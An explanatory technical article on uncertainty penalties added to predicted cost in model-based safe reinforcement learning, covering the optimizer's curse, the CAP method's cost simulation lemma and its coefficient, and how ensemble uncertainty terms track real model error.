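# Uncertainty penalties on predicted cost in model-based safe reinforcement learning, and how their size is set

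## Why plans made in a learned model cost more than predicted

In safe reinforcement learning, an uncertainty penalty is an amount added to the cost that a learned model predicts for an action, in proportion to how wrong the model may be about that action. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which represents damage or danger and has to stay under a limit. Agents that control real equipment often plan in a learned model of their surroundings because a simulated collision does no damage. No learned model is exact, so a plan that stays under the limit in the model can exceed it in reality. The penalty provides a safety margin for this error.

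### The decision problem and the learning loop

The usual statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) describes as a standard formulation and credits to Altman's work of 1999. At each time step t the environment is in some state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ) and incurs a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), and the environment moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution T(s′ | s, a). A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks what comes later: an amount t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size, so that with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 at every step, for ever, adds up to 100. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

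E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ C

where C is the cost limit. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. In a car-racing task used by Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, every step in which a wheel skids costs 1 and the limit is 0. Where the limit is above zero, it binds only the average: a feasible policy may still have single episodes that cost more than C.

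The agent does not know T, so a model-based method estimates it from experience. Ma and colleagues describe the basic safe version as a loop. The agent finds the best policy that is feasible in the current model, runs it in the real environment, records what happens, refits the model to all the data so far, and repeats. Some systems optimise a whole policy this way. Others replan at every step by scoring many candidate action sequences in the model and carrying out the first action of the best one.

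The loop does correct the model's errors, but only after the agent has carried out a dangerous plan. Ma and colleagues ran it on 100 randomly generated eight-by-eight gridworlds. Without a penalty, the loop converged to the best feasible policy, but along the way it produced more policies that broke the real cost limit than any of the penalised versions did.

### Optimisation selects the errors

Even an unbiased model can lead an agent to choose unsafe plans, because the agent looks for plans with low predicted costs and so favors those whose costs the model underestimates. If the agent chose plans at random, the errors would do little harm, since the model predicts too high as often as too low. Suppose the agent has 100 candidate plans, each with a true cost of 30, and the limit is 25, so none is safe. The model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero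 and standard deviation 5. Each plan then has about a 0.16 chance of a predicted cost below 25. About 16 of the 100 plans will look safe, and the chance that none will is about 3 in 100 million.

If the agent picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will be about 17.5 on average. This follows from the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), which puts the lowest of 100 normal draws about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. The prediction is then 7.5 units below the limit, but the plan's real cost is 5 above it. An agent that maximises reward under the limit has a milder form of the same problem. Every plan that passes does so because the model underestimated its cost by at least 5, and the average prediction among those plans is 22.4.

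More search makes this worse. With 10 candidates the expected lowest prediction is 22.3, and with 1,000 it is 13.8. Real planners search more than that. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) uses a small sampling planner that scores six rounds of 512 action sequences at each step just to find a starting point. These sequences are similar and share much of their error, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 3,072 independent draws. If all plans had the same error, choosing the lowest prediction would not favor plans whose costs were underestimated more. But the direction of the effect is the same whether or not the errors are independent. Let Jᵢ be the true cost of plan i and Ĵᵢ an unbiased prediction of it. The smallest prediction is never larger than any Ĵᵢ, so its expected value is never larger than any Jᵢ, including the smallest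 true cost. The two are equal only if the truly cheapest plan always has the lowest prediction.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect among decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they choose. For three options of equal value, the estimate of the apparent best is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The excess falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they lie three apart, according to Smith and Winkler's corrected table (2007). The overestimate is therefore largest when the options are nearly alike, as a planner's candidates tend to be. In reinforcement learning the effect is called model exploitation, or "planner overfitting" in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018).

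Most direct measurements of the bias in costs come from methods that learn a policy's total cost without a model of the environment. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the learned estimates of two such methods with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were too low throughout training in every environment they show. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same bias in a third method, and both groups trace it to the inequality above. These results are evidence about the selection mechanism rather than about learned models, but a planner in a learned model minimises over noisy estimates in the same way.

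Wu and colleagues add that cost estimates are more sensitive to error than reward estimates. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the agent compares a cost estimate with a fixed limit, so a small error can make a cost that is over the limit appear to be under it. Even a correct ranking is hard to achieve. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains a proof that, for finite problems and any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model that does not rank all policies exactly as reality does will reverse the order of some pair, unless it scores all policies the same. The possible size of the reversal depends on the horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose transition probabilities err by at most δ in total variation, the paper's rule of thumb bounds it by about 100δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and by 10,000δ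 when γ is 0.99. The theorem concerns reward, but discounted cost is a sum of the same form.

Checking the chosen plan in a second model trained on separate data removes the part of the error that is noise, but it can leave bias. The check works perfectly in the example of the 100 plans, because the second prediction played no part in the selection. It therefore averages 30 and shows that the first prediction was too low. But as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) explain in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, separate data does not remove bias that the two models share, and optimisation exploits this bias just as readily as noise. Both models may be too simple for the facts, for example, or may fall back on bland predictions where data is scarce. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard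 evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. These decisions are one-off rather than sequential, but a planning agent is if anything more vulnerable, since it can steer towards regions where data is scarce.

### The penalised cost

An uncertainty penalty acts before the selection instead of after it. The planner replaces the cost c(s, a) of each step by the penalised cost

c(s, a) + κu(s, a)

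and requires the total of this larger quantity to stay within C. The uncertainty term u estimates how wrong the model may be for that state and action, and the penalty coefficient κ, a number of zero or more, sets how much of it to add.

If u is the model's total uncertainty over a whole plan and equals 5 for each of the 100 plans above, then κ = 3 adds 15 to every predicted cost. A plan now passes only if the model predicted a cost below 10, which is four standard deviations below the true cost. The chance that any of the 100 plans passes is about 0.3%. A serious drawback is that safe plans can fail too, since one with a true cost of 20 would come out at about 35.

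The penalty is useful when u differs between plans. Suppose that 50 of the plans stay on familiar ground, where predictions err with a standard deviation of 1, and 50 lead through unfamiliar ground, where they err with a standard deviation of 7. The average squared error is the same as before. Without a penalty, about 12 plans look safe, practically all of them unfamiliar. If u equals each plan's standard deviation and κ stays at 3, an unfamiliar plan has a penalty of 21. It then passes only if its cost is underestimated by at least 26, and the chance that any of the 50 passes is about 0.5%. A familiar plan has a penalty of only 3, so one with a true cost of 20 has a penalised cost of about 23 and passes 98% of the time.

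All of this depends on u being larger where the predictions are worse. Ma and colleagues prove that if u bounds the model's error everywhere and κ is large enough, a plan that satisfies the penalised constraint in the model is also feasible in the real environment. An actual uncertainty estimate may not behave this way. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that no general result guarantees high model uncertainty where the risk of collision is high.

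### The coefficient, the multiplier and the limit

The Lagrange multiplier λ and the cost limit C also affect how careful an agent is, and are easily confused with κ. Many methods maximise reward − λ(cost − C) instead of imposing the constraint directly, so λ sets how much reward a unit of cost offsets. A designer can also set the cost limit below the true requirement, which gives every plan the same margin. Younger's planner similarly keeps a fixed distance of ε metres from every hazard, regardless of how uncertain the model's predictions are there.

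Consider a delivery robot with four routes and a limit of 25. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Reward | Predicted cost | u | Penalised cost, κ = 2 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 21 | 5 | 31 | 30 |
| Main road | 8 | 23 | 0.5 | 24 | 23 |
| Back lane | 7 | 18 | 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Detour | 4 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

With no penalty, the robot takes the shortcut, which offers the most reward and has a predicted cost of 21 but a true cost of 30. With κ = 2, only the main road and the detour stay within the limit, and the robot takes the main road, the best of the truly feasible routes. If the designer leaves out the penalty and lowers the limit to 20, the robot takes the back lane, whose true cost of 26 exceeds the original limit. If the designer instead fixes λ at 1, the robot takes the detour, which is safe but earns only half the reward of the main road.

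No choice of λ or of the limit leads to the main road. The model predicts a lower cost and a higher reward for the shortcut, so any rule that uses only those predictions will prefer it. Adjusting λ automatically doesn't help either. Most such methods raise λ while the estimated cost is over the limit and lower it otherwise. The model predicts a cost of 21 for the shortcut, which is under the limit, so λ falls to zero and the robot takes a route that costs more than predicted. The multiplier λ enforces the limit on the estimated cost, while κ corrects the estimate, and a method can use both. In the notation used here, Wu and colleagues maximise reward − λ(mean predicted cost + κ × standard deviation − C), where the mean and standard deviation come from several separately initialised estimators.

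The notation can be confusing because many papers write λ for what is κ here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the penalised reward as r − λu, where λ is not a Lagrange multiplier.

### From collision predictions to cost limits

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, penalised uncertainty in robots that learned to avoid obstacles from camera images. A neural network scored the risk of collision over the next few steps. The researchers added κ standard deviations of that score to its mean, converted the result into a probability and multiplied it by the square of the robot's speed. The robot therefore drove or flew slowly when the prediction was uncertain, and its collisions happened at low speed.

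They also tried the two rival settings, on a simulated quadrotor that was to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it approached the target speed but had high-speed crashes during training. With the term, it crashed at lower speeds but learned more slowly, and the largest values of κ kept it from ever reaching full performance. When they replaced the standard deviation with a constant, values of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, while 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. Giving collisions more weight did not make training safer. Their objective has no cost limit, so the constant and the collision weight only resemble a lowered C and a larger λ, but the results are consistent with the four routes. The benefit was less consistent on real machines. A radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, over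 just two runs per setting, while a real quadrotor crashed less but was slower to approach its target speed.

Three years later, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to reward in *MOPO*. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, so it can't discover its model's errors by acting. They subtract κu (κ is written λ in their paper) from the reward at each step and show that, if u bounds the model's error, a policy's total reward in reality is at least its total in the penalised model. Their method has no separate cost, and so no cost limit to satisfy.

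Ma and colleagues applied the argument to cost in their conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP) method, published at AAAI in 2022. They put the penalty inside the constraint, as c + κu. The value of κ that the theory calls for was so cautious that the planning problem might have no solution, and no single smaller value suited every task and stage of training. CAP therefore raises κ after an episode whose real cost exceeds C and lowers it after one whose cost stays below C. Later work has kept the uncertainty correction in other forms. For example, when the agent must also learn the cost function, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) modifies the predicted cost according to the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove.

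## When the penalised constraint guarantees real safety

Ma and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the true cost within the limit. They first bound how much the model underestimates a policy's total cost, using the model's errors at single time steps. They then bound those errors using the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state.

### From single steps to total cost

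For a fixed policy π, let J be its true expected total cost and Ĵ its predicted cost. The real environment draws the next state from T and the model draws it from T̂. The cost c(s, a) is the same in both. Let V(s) be the expected total cost of following π from state s in the real environment.

Now imagine that the agent follows π in the model for the first j transitions and in the real environment after that, and let Wⱼ be the expected total cost of this mixed run. W₀ is J, and Wⱼ approaches Ĵ as j grows, so J − Ĵ is the sum of all the differences Wⱼ − Wⱼ₊₁. Each difference is simple because the two runs differ in a single transition. Both follow the model up to step j. One then draws the next state s′ from T and the other from T̂, and from there both continue in the real environment, at an expected cost of V(s′). Adding up the differences gives

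J − Ĵ = γ Σ γᵗ E[ E_{s′∼T} V(s′) − E_{s′∼T̂} V(s′) ]

where the outer expectation is over the states and actions that π visits at step t in the model. The equation is exact. It is also convenient, since the planner can simulate those visits without touching the real environment.

The same function V has to appear in both inner expectations. In the appendix of Ma and colleagues, the first line of the proof uses the model's own value function in the second expectation and omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ). With these two different functions the equation fails, because each term would already be the whole gap from that state onwards, and adding the terms over all steps would count the same error many times. The next line uses a single function, and the lemma itself is correct.

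The next step replaces the unknown V by its largest possible value. Let d(s, a) be the total variation distance between T and T̂ for that state and action, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no next state in common. Suppose V always lies between 0 and some number β. Shifting a fraction d of the probability from the cheapest next state to the most expensive one raises the average of V by at most βd, so

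J ≤ Ĵ + γβ Σ γᵗ E[ d(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the cost simulation lemma. If u(s, a) is at least d(s, a) everywhere, the right-hand side is at most the total of c + γβu in the model. A planner that keeps that total within C therefore also keeps the true cost within C. The penalty coefficient κ is γβ.

Ma and colleagues state the lemma for a more general distance, the largest difference between the averages of f under T and under T̂ over all functions f in a chosen class. They then choose the class of all functions between −1 and 1 and identify the resulting distance with total variation, although it is twice that. The error is harmless for costs because V lies between 0 and β. Subtracting β/2 from V gives a function between −β/2 and β/2 without changing the difference between the two averages, which recovers the missing factor of two. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*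 (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) uses the same step.

Sometimes the penalty raises the predicted cost to exactly the true cost. For example, a pump that leaks forever at a cost of 1 per step has a true cost of 100 when γ = 0.99. The model wrongly gives the leak a 1% chance per step of stopping for good, so it predicts a cost of 50.25. The model's error is 0.01 while the pump leaks and 0 once the leak has stopped. With β = 100, the penalty is 0.99 for each leaking step, and the penalised cost is 50.25 × 1.99 = 100.

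A cruder u loses this precision. If the designer knows only that the error is at most 0.01 everywhere, the penalty continues after the leak has stopped, and the penalised cost is about 149, which is higher than the true cost of any policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use a pair of problems like the pump and its model to find the largest gap that a uniform error d can cause. When each step costs at most 1, that gap is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)), whereas the usual bound is γd/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, the two compare as follows.

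| Error d at every state and action | Usual bound on the gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99 |

The usual bound assumes that the model can misplace another fraction d of the probability at every step. Lobel and Parr point out that these fractions soon add up to more than 1. The two bounds nearly agree when d is much smaller than 1 − γ. An agent with little data is near the bottom of the table, where the penalty can be a hundred times larger than the largest error it has to cover.

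### The formula for finite problems

For problems with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u. The agent estimates each transition probability by the fraction of past visits on which that transition occurred. Let n(s, a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and δ the probability of failure that the designer accepts. Theorem 4.3 sets

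u(s, a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / 8n(s, a) )

and states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that is feasible under c + γβu in the model is also feasible in reality.

Corollary 4.4 extends this to a training run of K episodes by changing the logarithm to ln(4K|S||A|/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, all the policies the agent finds during training are then feasible in reality. The proof allows each episode a failure probability of δ/K, so the probability that any episode fails is at most δ. Because K is inside a logarithm, u grows slowly with the number of episodes. In the gridworld discussed below, going from one episode to 30 raises u by 16%.

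The penalty falls as 1/√n, like the error of an estimated frequency, so halving it takes four times as much data. It grows with √|S| because the agent has to estimate a probability for every possible next state. Qian and colleagues show that the error does grow with √|S| when all next states are equally likely, although a 2017 paper offered a bound without this growth.

The proof does not derive the constant 8. A standard inequality that Qian and colleagues quote gives a smaller bound than u for the gridworld, so u is large enough there. In very small problems, u can be slightly too small. For example, with two states, two actions, δ = 0.05, equally likely next states and many visits, the chance that u is too small for at least one state and action is about 6%.

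### Conditions of the guarantee

The bound on the error has to hold at every state and action, including those the agent has hardly tried, because the planner chooses its policy after u is fixed and its search is likely to find any place where u is too small. If the policy were chosen in advance, it would be enough for the total of u along its path to exceed the total error. In a finite problem, counting visits gives a bound that holds everywhere. For continuous states, Yu and colleagues assume in *MOPO* that an oracle supplies the bound, but use a heuristic in their experiments. Ma and colleagues also use a heuristic for continuous states.

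The lemma also assumes that the cost function is known. If the agent has to learn it, the penalty needs another term. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) study episodes of H steps and add (1 + H|S|) times a common error bound to each estimated cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself, and H|S| covers the error in the transitions.

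β must be at least the largest value V can take under any policy from any state. If each step costs at most 1, this gives β = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, which accounts for much of the coefficient's size. Some problems allow a smaller β. For example, if a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, the total cost can never exceed 1, so β = 1 is enough. The designer can't set β to the cost limit C, because C restricts only the average cost from the starting states, and the cost from some later states may be much higher. Doing so would also assume that the policy stays within C, which the proof is supposed to establish.

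Two other methods can reduce the coefficient, but both have drawbacks. Yu and colleagues mention in *MOPO* that β can instead limit how quickly V changes between states. Under the matching distance, a next state that is only slightly off then counts as a small error. They prefer the cruder version because such a limit on V is generally impossible to verify. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of V instead of its maximum. This changes the main factor in the penalty from 2H to 8√H, which is smaller when an episode has more than 16 steps. However, their penalty also has a term that contains 10⁴H²|S|² and becomes small only after a huge number of visits.

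A subtler problem is that the proof of Theorem 4.3 treats the visit counts as fixed, when they are random. The inequality it uses holds for a number of samples chosen in advance, but how often the agent returns to a state depends on what happened on earlier visits. An agent that was unlucky in some state may avoid it afterwards and never correct the bad estimate. Dividing δ among the K episodes does not solve this, since the counts are random within each episode too.

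A bound that holds for all visit counts at once does solve it. One version appears in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024). In the notation used here, it bounds d by √(x/2n), where

x = ln(|S||A|/δ) + (|S| − 1)(1 + ln(1 + n/(|S| − 1)))

The last logarithm is there because n can vary. In the gridworld, this bound is larger than the u of Theorem 4.3 from about 190 visits on, so it does not always justify the theorem's u. A simpler repair is to divide δ among all the values that the count can take. Liu and colleagues include both the number of episodes and their length in the logarithm. For a run of 15,000 steps, the same repair would close the gap in the proof while raising the gridworld's u by only about 40%.

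### The theoretical coefficient in the gridworld

The remaining condition is that some policy satisfies the penalised constraint. The gridworld of Ma and colleagues shows how demanding this is. It has 64 squares, and the agent can move in four directions. On 20% of moves it slips in a random direction. The discount factor is 0.99. The cost limit is 0.1, evidently an average per step, since a total of 0.1 would allow almost no cost. The limit on the discounted total is then 10.

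With δ = 0.05, the formula gives

u = √(64 × ln(20,480) / 8n) ≈ 8.9/√n

The total variation distance is never more than 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information, and u stays above 1 until the agent has tried an action about 80 times in a given square. Training lasts 30 rounds of 500 steps, or 15,000 steps in total, which averages about 59 steps for each of the 256 combinations of square and action.

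The coefficient γβ is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the penalty is about 880/√n per step. After 59 visits it is 115, although no real step costs more than 1. Capping u at 1 would only reduce the penalty to 99. Even if the agent had spent all 15,000 steps on a single action in a single square, the penalty there would still be 7.2 per step, against a limit of 0.1. No policy, however safe, could therefore satisfy the theorem's constraint at any point in the run. The penalty alone would fall to 0.1 only after about 78 million visits to every square and action on the agent's path, and the actual cost would then have to be zero.

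Tighter statistical bounds reduce the coefficient but do not change this conclusion. The inequality quoted by Qian and colleagues gives 5.1/√n instead of 8.9/√n, which lowers the coefficient to about 510. A designer who also knew that the agent can reach only neighbouring squares could lower it to about 240.

Corollary 4.4 guarantees that every solution found during training is safe. When no policy satisfies the constraint, this is true only because there are no solutions. The agent still has to act in the first episode, and the corollary does not guarantee that those actions are safe.

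### Starting from a known safe policy

Methods that prove zero violations throughout training usually fill this gap by assuming that the agent already knows one safe policy. Liu and colleagues assume a policy π⁰ with a known true cost c⁰ below the limit. The agent runs π⁰ repeatedly to collect data, until the penalised cost of π⁰ falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and the limit. From then on, at least one policy is certain to satisfy the penalised constraint, and the agent chooses among those that do, using optimistic reward estimates to encourage exploration. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy it runs has a true expected cost above the limit.

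The wait can be very long. If a problem of the gridworld's size has 100-step episodes, a cost limit of 10 and a safe policy that costs 5, the constants in the proof would require the agent to repeat that policy for more than three trillion episodes. This assumes that the policy always follows the same path, which is the best case for collecting data quickly. The penalty here is even larger than in Theorem 4.3, mainly because it grows with |S| rather than √|S|. The analysis is primarily meant to show how the loss of reward grows with the number of episodes, and the constants matter less for that.

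Yu, Lee and colleagues call the assumption of a known safe policy necessary because the agent has no information about the environment at the beginning. Newer work has only partly weakened this assumption. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that learn to balance several rewards, and these also start from a policy that is strictly within the limits. If the agent knows such a policy but not its cost, it can estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid all violations. If it knows neither, it has to find a safe policy first, and the guarantee is then only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which derives a coefficient for continuous problems with the same factor of 1/(1 − γ), also assumes a safe policy at the start.

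CAP has no such policy to fall back on. Before the first episode in the gridworld, Ma and colleagues set κ to a high value such as 10 and try to solve the penalised problem. If it has no solution, they halve κ and try again, keeping the first value that yields a plan. The theorem gives no guarantee for this value, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the first policy may break the constraint.

### The size used in practice

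In their gridworld experiments, Ma and colleagues write the penalty as κ/√n, with all the constants absorbed into κ. The theorem then requires a κ of about 880. They tried fixed values of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so even the largest was almost 9,000 times too small for the guarantee to apply. Their search for a starting value begins almost 90 times too low. The theorem does not cover penalties as small as those the adjusted coefficient produced, so the lack of violations under that coefficient is not evidence for the theorem, although Ma and colleagues regard it as support.

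Much smaller coefficients can work because the proof combines several worst-case assumptions. It allows V to differ by 100 between possible next states, and assumes that every model error lowers the predicted cost as much as possible. In a gridworld, the possible next states are neighbouring squares, which often have similar future costs, and the model's errors are about as likely to raise the predicted cost as to lower it.

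Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 over the squares an action can lead to. After n visits, the model's average of V is typically off by about 1/√n, in either direction. If a policy divides its time evenly among the 64 squares and takes one action in each, these independent errors partly cancel, and the gap between true and predicted cost is typically about 0.99/8, or 0.12, times 1/√n per step. A κ of 0.1 is similar in size to this 0.12.

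That error is typical of a policy chosen in advance. The planner tends to select policies whose errors do not cancel, so a safe κ would have to be larger, by an amount that depends on how V varies between neighbouring states and how extensively the planner searches. The theorem justifies adding a multiple of 1/√n to the cost of each step and summing it over the states that the policy visits in the model. It does not determine which multiple, far below 880, would be enough for a particular task.

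## What the uncertainty term measures

Visit counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same states many times. A robot whose state consists of 17 real numbers practically never does, so almost every count is 0 or 1. Designers then have to compute u from the learned model. Most use an ensemble, a group of models with the same design that start from different random settings and often learn from different samples of the data.

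Each member i of the ensemble predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) relates these numbers to two kinds of uncertainty. Each σᵢ estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the environment itself. The differences between the means reflect epistemic uncertainty, which vanishes as data accumulates. The cost simulation lemma requires a bound on the model's error. An epistemic term seems appropriate because more data usually reduces that error, but several common terms also include aleatoric uncertainty.

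### The terms in use

Ma and colleagues use a different term for each type of problem. In the gridworld it is 1/√n. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, it is the largest standard deviation that any of five models predicts:

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all the state's coordinates. Yu and colleagues used the same term earlier in *MOPO*.

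In the car-racing task the agent sees only images, and the term is the variance of the members' mean predictions, where μ̄ is the average of the N means:

u = (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The planner in this task uses PlaNet, a model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the hidden state, and predicts how that list changes. Measuring the spread among predictions requires several models, and PlaNet has only one transition model, so Ma and colleagues train five extra models to predict the next hidden state and measure the spread among those. The planner never uses their predictions, so the spread is only indirect evidence about the errors of the model it does use. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider uncertainty in hidden-state models underexplored.

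*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, and only its epistemic part. The paper assumes that, with high probability, the true dynamics lie within β of these standard deviations of the mean prediction at every state and action. The lemma requires the same of u. Proving that such a β exists requires a known limit on how complicated the dynamics can be.

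That limit comes from the theory of Gaussian processes, an older type of model. A Gaussian process starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the unknown function's values at two inputs are related. After measurements at x₁, …, xₙ with noise variance v, the posterior variance at x, which is the uncertainty that remains there, is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k(x)

where K contains the kernel values between the measured inputs, k(x) those between x and the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. If k(x, x) = 1 and all n measurements are at x itself, this comes to v/(n + v). The standard deviation is then close to √(v/n), so it falls like the count-based term.

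Unlike a count of observations, the posterior standard deviation of a Gaussian process also responds to data at nearby inputs. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, unlimited data at one point reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.10 at a distance of a tenth of the kernel's length scale, and to 0.80 at one full length scale. The formula for the posterior variance does not include the measured outcomes, so a surprising result leaves the variance unchanged unless the designer refits the kernel. Bayesian neural networks use a probability distribution over the network's weights, usually an approximate one, and measure uncertainty by the spread of predictions across that distribution.

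### Two actions in opposite order

The choice of uncertainty term can change which of two actions looks more uncertain. Suppose five models predict a robot's next position after it drives over gravel and after it takes a smooth ramp. The robot has driven over gravel thousands of times, and its wheels slip there at random. It has hardly ever used the ramp.

| | Gravel | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 1.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 2.5 |
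| Predicted standard deviations | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Total standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The total standard deviation in the last row is the square root of the sum of the average σᵢ² and the variance of the means, so it combines both kinds of uncertainty.

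Suppose driving over the gravel and taking the ramp each have a predicted cost of 10, the limit is 12, and κ = 5. If u is the largest predicted standard deviation, the penalized cost is 15.5 for the gravel and 11.5 for the ramp, so only the ramp is within the limit and the planner takes it. If u is the standard deviation of the means, the penalized cost is 10.3 for the gravel and 13.5 for the ramp, so the planner drives over the gravel and avoids the ramp, about which the models have learned little.

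### Noise that more data does not remove

As the robot collects more data, the spread of the five models' means approaches zero for both actions. Their predicted standard deviations for gravel settle near 1, the true size of the slip. A penalty based on the largest predicted standard deviation therefore stays at about 5 for every step on gravel, even when the models are perfect. For a policy that always drives on gravel, with γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties add up to about 500.

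The designer can remove this surplus only by lowering κ, which also lowers the penalty where it is still needed. Reducing the gravel penalty to 0.1 requires a κ of about 0.1. That κ lowers the ramp's penalty to 0.03, even though the models' predictions for the ramp still differ widely.

The constraint gives no reason to penalise noise in this way, because it limits expected cost, and the prediction of expected cost already averages over the random slips. A designer who wants to avoid single bad episodes may have good reason to penalise noise, but would then be applying a different constraint.

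For a given error in the mean, more noise reduces the penalty that the lemma requires. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose means differ by Δ, have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An error of 0.2 gives a distance of 0.08 if σ is 1, and 0.68 if σ is 0.1. The theoretical coefficient in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* therefore has the standard deviation of the noise in its denominator. Without noise, any nonzero error gives a distance of 1, so this version of the theory can't guide the choice of penalty in deterministic problems.

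The predicted standard deviation may still be worth keeping, because it can reflect errors that disagreement between models misses. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes a third source of error, model inadequacy, which means that even the best model of the chosen type may be wrong however much data it has. Suppose a vehicle's braking distance in metres is exactly v²/10 at speed v, and five models fit straight lines to data spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second. With enough data, all five arrive at the line v − 1.67. At 10 metres per second they all predict 8.33 metres, so their disagreement is zero, but the true distance is 10 metres. If each model also estimates the standard deviation of its errors, it will arrive at about 0.75 metres, although the braking involves no randomness. Multiplying that standard deviation by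 a coefficient of 2.3 would cover the 1.67-metre error at 10 metres per second.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, found that learned variances detect error caused by limited model capacity, and that they complement methods designed to identify a lack of data. But a large predicted standard deviation can come from either real noise or a poor fit, and only a poor fit warrants a penalty.

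### How well the terms track real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty terms with the errors of learned models on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In one test, they trained the models on one set of recorded data and measured their errors on data from other policies. In the other, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and picked the five whose rewards the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action the model had generated into the real simulator and compared the next states. The table gives the rank correlation between each term and the squared error. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

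| Term | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
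| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The last two terms compare the members' whole distributions, and Lu and colleagues suspect that these terms are too sensitive to how well each member estimates its own distribution. The other four perform similarly. Ma and colleagues use the plain variance of the means for images. None of the six terms is the same as this, but the largest difference between two members' means is the closest.

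All the environments were deterministic, which favors the terms that include predicted standard deviations, because without real noise any standard deviation a model predicts is a sign of poor fit. The HalfCheetah experiment of Ma and colleagues was also deterministic, so it could not reveal the problem with gravel. The ranking of the terms might well be different in a noisy environment.

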